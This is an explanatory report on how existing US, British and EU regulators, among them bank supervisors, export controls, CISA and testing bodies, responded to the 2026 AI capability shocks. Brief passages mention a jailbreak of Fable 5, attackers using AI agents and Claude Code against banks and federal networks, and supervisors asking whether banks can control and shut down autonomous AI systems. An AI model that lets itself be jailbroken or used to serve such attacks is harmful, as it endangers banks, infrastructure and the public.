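# Which existing regulators act on AI when a new capability surprises governments

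## Capability shocks, mandates and the events of 2026

Most countries regulate by sector. A legislature creates one agency to keep banks sound, another to control exports of military technology and another to protect personal data, and defines each one's powers in a statute. Few of these statutes mention artificial intelligence. Yet general-purpose AI models now write software, search it for security flaws and help with biological research, so a single new model can affect the work of a dozen agencies without any of them being in charge of it.

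On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Over the next three months the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Commerce Department and the White House all responded, either using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes or acting without formal powers.

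### Four terms

A *capability shock* is the disclosure or release of an AI model whose abilities governments had not prepared for and feel they must respond to within days or weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest example. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, reports that the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to a vetted group of companies, for defensive work. That same day, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks.

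The definition depends more on how prepared governments are than on how capable the model is, so a model can apparently shock a government without being much more capable than those already on sale. In June, a report of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) alarmed US officials about a later Anthropic model, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests, in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, a trade publication's review of the episode, also concluded that the reports behind the government's decision described abilities already present in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models.

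Software may also have been an easy case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' warning to patch their code. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, and nobody can recall an open model once its developer has published it.

An *AI mandate* is a duty or power over AI systems or their developers that a legislature has expressly given to an agency. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives one to the European Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The US Congress had given no federal agency a comparable power when Mythos appeared. The closest US equivalent was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department that tests frontier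 models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers. According to the accounting firm EY, one round of these agreements was announced on 5 May.

A *legal lever* is a power an agency can use, such as an examination, a licence requirement, a directive or an exclusion from contracts. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue a binding operational directive requiring civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw in their own networks by a set date, but that directive does not bind a hospital, a bank or an AI developer.

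Finally, *de facto authority* is the ability, without an AI mandate, to use other legal powers or informal pressure to change what AI developers or users do. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the Trump administration.

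### Where an agency's power comes from

A US federal agency can do only what Congress has authorised by statute and spend only what Congress has appropriated. It has no general power to protect the public. Similar limits apply in Britain, where a public body that exceeds its statutory powers acts unlawfully, and in the European Union, whose institutions may act only within the powers that member states conferred on them by treaty. The US President also needs legal authority to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed it.

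A president can therefore tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but cannot add to them. The order on AI and cybersecurity that Donald Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stays within that limit. It sets deadlines for agencies, asks developers for voluntary cooperation, and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration gave up little with this disclaimer, since it could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Funding also limits the order, which relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for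 2027 funding for the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order told it to form.

When a model surprises officials, government lawyers search existing statutes for a power whose wording might cover the new facts, but the fit can be poor. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5, citing an export rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd because the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also considers whether sanctions law would have been a better basis, but finds only "a checkerboard of authority".

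### Rules, shortcuts and courts

An agency with a suitable power can apply it to a whole industry by writing a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual procedure, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and states its legal basis. Anyone may then submit written comments, which the agency must consider before publishing a final rule with its reasons. The rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later. The process commonly takes a year or more, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview.

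Agencies can avoid the delay in several ways. An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", where the procedure would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, and the Act exempts military and foreign-affairs functions. Guidance, such as a letter to banks about what their examiners expect, needs no comment period because it does not formally bind anyone. An order addressed to a single company does not need one either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses, has long used "is-informed" letters to tell individual companies that they now need a licence for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool against chip exports to China, but calls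 the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Some statutes also contain their own emergency powers. After the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued security directives to pipeline operators without a comment period. It then spent two years revising them because, according to Notice & Comment, the first versions lacked procedural detail.

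Shortcuts also make government action less public. The April meeting with the banks left, in the same essay's words, "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". The White House met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary testing framework that followed from the June order, but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. A notice-and-comment rule would have had to address its coverage at the draft stage.

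Courts are the main check on an agency after it acts. People or companies harmed by an agency's final decision can generally ask a federal court to set it aside, either because the agency reasoned badly or because the statute does not allow what it did. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, which favoured agencies that wanted to put an old power to a new use. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute best means, although they may still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion. The Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, a requirement that lawyers call the major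 questions doctrine.

Borrowed authority is thus easier to challenge in theory than it was a few years ago, but this may matter less when events move quickly. Congress has exempted export-control functions from the ordinary review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so challengers must rely on narrower claims, for example that the order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute. Litigation is also slow, so a legally doubtful order can have most of its effect before any judge rules on it. One company sued over the Commerce letter on 23 June, eleven days after Anthropic received it, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

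### The events of 2026

Most of the events took place between 7 April and 30 June, but in February the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That finding lets agencies exclude a supplier from government contracts on security grounds. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce order in June raised questions about whether this feud had played a part, and that allies of the administration denied it.

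In the autumn the White House unveiled a second executive order on AI and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Brennan Center |
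| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair brief bank chiefs | Notice & Comment |
| 5 May | CAISI announces voluntary testing agreements with several developers | EY |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Federal Register |
| 5 June | He issues a memorandum on AI for national security agencies (NSPM-11) | Congressional Research Service |
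| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for everyone | Anthropic |
| 23 June | A company sues over the Commerce letter | Harvard Law Review |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms a limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Stratfor |
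| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws its controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | Anthropic |
| July | GPT-5.6 goes on general release | CyberScoop |
| Early August | The White House completes the voluntary testing framework but does not publish it | Constantin |
| 29 September | The White House unveils a "super intelligence" executive order and an industry accord | Robles |
| 13 October | The framework remains unpublished | Conner |

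### Who can reach whom

Formal assignments were a poor predictor of who acted. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, notes that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the June order gave it a leading role. Neither the order nor the memorandum gave BIS a task, but ten days after the President signed the order, BIS used its export powers and two frontier models went offline worldwide.

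BIS could do this because it has power over the developer. A bank examiner can press a bank to patch its systems, and a prosecutor can charge someone who used a model to break into a network, but neither step changes what the model's other users can do with it. CISA's directives apply only to the civilian government. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, deals with developers directly. Under the June order, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". But the order lets developers decline to take part, so the NSA has to rely on their consent or on whatever pressure accompanies the request.

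| Type of agency | Original task | Lever | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisors, such as the Federal Reserve | Keep banks and the financial system sound | Examinations, guidance, private briefings | The user (a bank); the developer only where the law allows direct oversight of a critical third party, a technology supplier on which many financial firms depend |
| Civilian cyber agencies, such as CISA | Defend civilian government networks and advise operators of critical infrastructure | Binding operational directives, warnings | Government itself; others only through advice |
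| Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Gather foreign intelligence and secure classified networks | Classified testing, designation of covered frontier models | The developer, by consent |
| Export-control authorities, such as BIS | Control exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses | Licence requirements, is-informed letters | The developer, and users through it |
| Defence ministries | Equip and run the armed forces | Contract terms, supply-chain risk designations | Government's own use; the developer as a supplier |
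| Testing bodies, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Measure what AI models can do | Voluntary testing agreements | The developer, by consent |
| Privacy, consumer-protection and online-safety regulators | Protect personal data, consumers and people online | Investigations, orders, fines | The developer, where it handles personal data or serves the public; business users on the same terms |
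| Transport and other infrastructure regulators, such as the TSA | Keep essential services safe and secure | Emergency security directives | The user (an operator) |
| Prosecutors | Enforce criminal law | Computer-crime and fraud charges | The user who commits the crime |

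## Financial supervisors: authority over banks and their suppliers

Banks run on long chains of commercial and open-source software, and few industries attract more cyberattacks. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, points out that a sharp rise in attackers' abilities could therefore do damage well beyond any single institution. Unlike most industries, finance also has supervisors who can inspect a company at any time without suspecting it of an offence. Supervisors already had examiners working with the largest US banks when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

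### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington at short notice. Many were already in the city for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators class all six banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at any one could spread through the financial system.

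Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know what Mythos and similar models might do, and to take precautions. Neither Bloomberg's report nor the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), mentions a deadline or any other formal demand. Both relied on unnamed sources, and accounts still differ on details. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, written about two months later, reports that the meeting took place at the White House and that Anthropic executives attended.

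Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the limited release as its own decision. If Hassett was right, officials had a say in the timing of a model's release two months before the Commerce Department used any legal power over the company. A remark in a television interview is weak evidence of an agreement, however. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

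Other central banks held similar conversations. On 10 April the Bank of Canada and the Canadian finance ministry met bank executives to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic's model came up. The Bank of England planned to ask the heads of leading banks and insurers how they were preparing. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*.

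### Requests and expectations

Bessent needed no statutory authority to hold the meeting, but a Treasury Secretary has little direct authority over individual banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, but federal law bars the Secretary from intervening in its cases. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of all the banks at the meeting. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many of the smaller state-chartered banks.

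Banks take an informal request seriously because the agency that makes it, or a sister agency, will later examine them. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating, and a poor rating can block a merger or raise the price of deposit insurance. Supervisors can therefore steer a whole industry by publishing what they expect. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. The three bodies encouraged firms to use automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks, and to keep track of flaws in their suppliers' software, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the EU's three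 financial supervisory authorities called in August for stronger governance and more consistent supervision.

Some of these expectations conflict. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, explains the difficulty in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish. After that, banks have usually had more time to install the patch, because writing a working attack was slow. A frontier model can shorten that work to less than a day, and it can use the patch itself to find the flaw. Banks should therefore install patches almost immediately, but financial rules also require them to test changes before applying them to critical systems. A supervisor who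 simply tells a bank to patch faster may cause an outage while trying to prevent a break-in. In July 2024, outages from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike cost the Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

### Examinations, orders and capital

Banks must answer the questions examiners ask them. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that US examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) identified the agencies as the OCC and the Federal Reserve and linked the questions mainly to credit decisions, a long-standing supervisory concern that has little to do with Mythos.

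By October, supervisors' questions had become more relevant to frontier models. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they relied on AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a short Chinese summary of the same news, adds that examiners asked how quickly a bank could shut down such a system, and that the agencies were still collecting information and had issued no binding new rules.

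If an examiner is not satisfied with the answers, they usually send the bank's board a confidential finding, called a "matter requiring attention", that lists what to fix. Section 1818 of title 12 of the US Code lets an agency issue formal orders against a bank that breaks the law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The agency serves a notice of charges and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later, after which it can order the bank to stop the practice and take specific steps to repair the damage. Most banks consent without a hearing. If the practice is likely to cause insolvency or serious losses before the hearing ends, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to block it. Agencies can also remove executives, and for the gravest knowing violations they can fine a bank more than $2 million a day.

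The Capital One case is one example of how supervisors use these powers after a cyberattack. In 2019 a former Amazon employee stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. In August 2020, more than a year after the theft became public, the OCC fined the bank $80 million and ordered it to improve its risk management, but the OCC took no public action against Amazon.

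Supervisors find it harder to act before an attack. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit the term "unsafe or unsound practice" to conduct that has materially harmed a bank's finances or is likely to do so, or that puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Under that definition, an examiner who wanted to act on an unpatched flaw before anyone exploited it would have to show that the flaw was likely to cause serious loss.

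Supervisors can also make a bank hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. International standards require capital for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. This includes the risk of cyberattacks. Bloomberg notes that banks have sometimes resented this requirement because operational risk is harder to measure than the risk of a bad loan. US agencies can raise the minimum for a single bank, but capital requirements are poorly suited to a sudden advance in AI. They are usually based on the size of a bank's business and its past losses, neither of which changes when a developer announces a new model. More capital can help a bank survive a larger theft, but it does not get a payment system running again sooner. No supervisor is known to have raised a bank's requirement because of frontier AI.

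### Suppliers in the United States

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 (12 U.S.C. § 1867(c)), when a US bank hires another company to perform certain services, the bank's supervisor may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must also notify its supervisor of the arrangement within 30 days. The Act's list of services dates from when banks worked on paper, and includes sorting cheques, posting interest, and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". The agencies have long treated data processing and cloud hosting as covered, and Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia in 2019.

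A model developer that sells its services to a bank could fall under the same provision, at least where the model does work such as checking transactions or preparing accounts. No US agency has announced an examination of Anthropic, OpenAI or any other specialist developer. An examination could have taken place without an announcement, because the agencies keep their reports on service providers confidential and share them mainly with client banks.

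Even a completed examination would give the agency limited control. Section 1818 applies in full to a "bank service company", a term the statute uses only for companies that banks own. To issue an order against an independent contractor, an agency must show that the contractor knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation or unsafe practice, and that this caused or was likely to cause real harm to the bank. Selling a bank a model that later turns out to have alarming abilities would rarely meet that test. A rule in force since 2022 requires a bank to tell its supervisor of a serious computer incident within 36 hours. It also places a duty directly on service providers, which must promptly warn their client banks of a disruption lasting four hours or more. That duty covers incidents at the provider, so it would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about Mythos.

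The gap in supervisory authority is wider for credit unions. Congress gave their federal supervisor authority over suppliers to deal with the year 2000 bug, but let that authority expire at the end of 2001.

### Critical third parties in Britain and the EU

Britain has a separate regime for suppliers on which much of the financial system depends. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament granted the necessary powers in 2023. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them.

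The rules began on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury named the first critical third parties in July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These subsidiaries must follow six general rules, such as acting prudently and dealing openly with regulators, and more detailed rules on resilience. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) includes annual self-assessments among their duties. The regulators can investigate a critical third party, direct it to act or refrain from acting, and in serious cases limit the services it provides to financial firms.

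The British list includes no specialist AI developer. It does give regulators some authority over the corporate group of Google, which develops frontier models and sells them through its cloud business, but their concern is the resilience of the services that group supplies to British finance. A committee of MPs had asked for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury expects to add more companies over time, but the process takes around six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. It includes a regulator's recommendation and a letter to the company, which opens a period of about three months. If a regulator had recommended Anthropic on 7 April, designation would have come in October.

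The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three EU supervisory authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers, which many firms could not easily replace. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as cloud providers, data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) argues that some companies outside the list could have met the criteria, and notes that a global outage on the day of publication showed how much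 firms depend on a wider set of suppliers.

The authorities inspect these companies through joint teams with national supervisors, but PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU-level staff at only about 30. Their main tool is a recommendation, and a supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. The authorities can fine a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. They can publicly disclose a rejection, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. Inspections outside the EU need the consent of both the supplier and the country concerned. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported in January that regulators might have limited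 control over cloud providers even where the list included their EU subsidiaries.

On 2 December 2026, officials at a meeting in Paris suggested that the regime would probably extend to specialist AI developers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The 2025 list includes no such developers. Adding them could take time, because the authorities revise the list once a year and the registers may not show an AI developer's importance. A bank that uses a model through another company's software may record only its contract with that company. The ESRB warns that registers can miss such dependencies and that some institutions do not have to keep a register.

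### What supervisors were asking for by the end of the year

Reports from international financial bodies became more urgent over the summer, but none of these bodies can give orders to banks or developers. The main concern in the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), published in June, was the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how far the damage spreads through shared suppliers. The paper argued that private companies have too little incentive to manage this risk alone, since others bear much of the cost of a failure.

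The ESRB and the Bank of England both published warnings on 7 July. The ESRB said frontier models had structurally increased systemic cyber risk and that no fully effective framework existed to mitigate it. It expected the technology to help attackers more in the short to medium term, but defenders more in the long run. The Bank of England argued similarly in its half-yearly stability report, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). European supervisors also wanted banks to defend themselves with the best models, but Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave EU institutions no access. Anthropic later granted access, then withdrew it when the US imposed export controls. The ESRB therefore looked beyond financial law and suggested that the EU's AI Act, which covers developers wherever they are based if they sell into the EU, might address some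 of its concerns.

At the end of August, Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to rebuild their systems on empty machines ("bare metal") when nothing already installed can be trusted (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). In September the FCA published a review of how firms were preparing, in which it warned that frontier models may expose weaknesses in their existing arrangements (Linklaters, *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*).

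By October, supervisors had shifted their main focus to recovery. Anand and colleagues found that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks for better recovery plans because officials feared that serious disruption would come sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank shared that fear and thought major damage was possible within six months. Focusing on recovery is sensible for agencies that cannot control what developers release, because they can check whether a bank is able to rebuild its payment system whichever model an attacker uses.

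Not every authority thought new rules were necessary. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a Dubai Financial Services Authority research paper that says it is not official policy, considers existing rules on cybersecurity and suppliers still relevant. It asks whether faster attacks mean supervisors should apply and test those rules with different assumptions. On 3 December, however, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Only the maker of closed software can repair it, so banks cannot fix the patching problem themselves.

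### The Treasury's clearinghouse

In the United States, the Treasury took on part of this repair problem for the whole economy. The executive order of 2 June gave it 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the help of the cyber and security agencies. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that many organisations don't separately scan the same software and overwhelm its makers with duplicate reports. It also checks whether reported flaws are real, ranks them by urgency and helps to distribute patches. FedScoop reported that Bessent defended the order's voluntary approach the day after it was issued.

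The White House announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that the Treasury implements it with CISA and the Defense Department, and that companies take part voluntarily. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) describes it as serving both government agencies and private organisations, so the Treasury, which usually deals with finance, now helps set priorities for software that hospitals and power companies also use. The June order also told agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models. Small banks were not invited to the April meeting, and this help may matter more to them than the meeting did.

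According to CyberScoop, the administration said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to patch first. Its later results are hard to judge from public information. Gold Eagle can tell a software maker that a flaw is urgent, but the order gave it no power to make the company write a patch or a bank install one.

### One bank, one cloud supplier and two developers

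Suppose OCC examiners find that a US bank could not withstand an AI-driven attack. Its payment system runs old software on Amazon's cloud. The bank patches that software once a month, and an intruder could also delete the backups. The bank uses one developer's model to answer customers, but the likely attacker would use a model from another developer that has no dealings with the bank.

The OCC has the most control over the bank. It can issue a confidential finding that sets deadlines for the bank to patch faster, keep separate backups and fully test its recovery. If the bank delays, the OCC can seek a formal order, and if serious losses look imminent, it can impose a temporary one the same day. It can also make the bank take a vulnerable service offline or stop using a supplier whose risks the bank cannot manage.

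The OCC can examine the services Amazon performs for the bank and press Amazon to correct weaknesses. If Amazon refuses, the OCC's practical option is to order the bank to renegotiate its contract or move its systems elsewhere, which could take years. A British regulator could give a direction directly to Amazon's designated subsidiary. An EU overseer could send that subsidiary a recommendation, and if the subsidiary didn't follow it, national supervisors could eventually make banks stop using the service.

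The developer of the customer-service model is a supplier too, so the OCC might examine how it protects the bank's data and how reliably it provides the service. British or EU overseers could do something similar if they designated the developer. But these powers concern the service the financial firm receives, so they would not let a supervisor delay the developer's next model, require stronger safeguards for the general public or decide who else may use the model.

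Bank supervisors have even less authority over the model an attacker uses, because its developer supplies nothing to the bank. In October CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A bank supervisor could respond to such an attack by ordering banks to strengthen their defences and warning other agencies, but it could not order either developer to cut off the hacker's access.

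## Cyber and signals-intelligence agencies: directives, warnings and testing

CISA and the NSA defend US government networks, but they can give binding orders only to other parts of government. They influence companies through the information companies report to them and through advice that companies can ignore. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI cannot give companies orders either.

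### Orders within government

Section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, issue binding operational directives in response to a known or reasonably suspected security risk. If the threat is substantial, CISA can issue an emergency directive requiring any lawful action on a system, including switching it off. In December 2020, for example, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program that Russian intelligence had secretly altered.

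These powers do not cover national security systems, which hold classified information or directly support military and intelligence work. The NSA's director is the "national manager" for those systems, and a presidential memorandum of January 2022 gave the national manager a similar power to issue binding and emergency directives.

On 10 June, nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CISA changed its patching deadlines by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The executive order of 2 June had directed it to speed up the defence of civilian systems. In its notice of the directive, CISA (2026) wrote that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

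Under the previous rules, agencies had 15 days to fix flaws in systems connected to the internet and roughly two weeks to fix any flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to the software company Automox. The new directive sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they gain. Agencies have three days to deal with a flaw that meets all four. Less dangerous flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait until the next scheduled upgrade, according to the email-security company Paubox. It also cites an analysis of one large civilian agency, where 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait until the next upgrade.

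Sorting flaws this way makes sense if models find them faster than people can patch them. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it, so one that a model has just found would not ordinarily get the three-day deadline. The directive partly allows for late discovery by requiring agencies, in some cases, to check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch.

CISA has few ways to punish an agency that misses a deadline. SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 directive behind the catalogue required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for lateness. Patching has also slowed across the economy. According to Paubox, Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 38% of catalogued flaws in 2024, and the 2026 edition of the same study put the figure at 26%.

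The directive does not bind contractors directly, but it can affect some of them through their government contracts. CISA told agencies to check that their contracts let them comply. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, made its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December, so cloud companies have to follow those rules to keep their federal customers.

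By the autumn, short deadlines were in regular use. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

Evidence that AI was helping attackers took longer to appear. In July CyberScoop quoted Will Loucks, an intelligence official in the White House cyber office, as saying that the number of known flaws had risen sharply and that attackers were exploiting them faster. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who now runs an industry group that shares threat information, said his members saw AI making attacks faster and slightly larger, but had not yet seen the predicted surge. By December CISA had issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), describing "numerous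 incidents" in which attackers had used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents used familiar techniques against familiar flaws, but worked faster and against more targets. CISA recommended that all organisations follow the June directive's priorities.

### CISA's lost staff

CISA needs staff to help a small city or a hospital follow its advice, though its directives have the same legal force regardless of staffing. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the past year, was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed director. The June order nevertheless added to CISA's work by requiring it to deliver AI-based defensive tools to agencies and help the Treasury and the NSA design a classified test of models' cyber abilities.

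CISA still had an acting chief in November, when Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, described an internal memo telling senior leaders to consider the agency's new priorities in every decision. Earlier that month, the White House had promoted an AI task force that did not include CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA's absence may be a greater loss than it appears, because the agency cannot give these operators orders and relies on close relationships with them to get their cooperation.

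### Reporting laws

CISA can warn others only about attacks it knows of, and it has long relied on victims to volunteer that information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is meant to change that. It requires covered companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it can request the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Attorney General to go to court.

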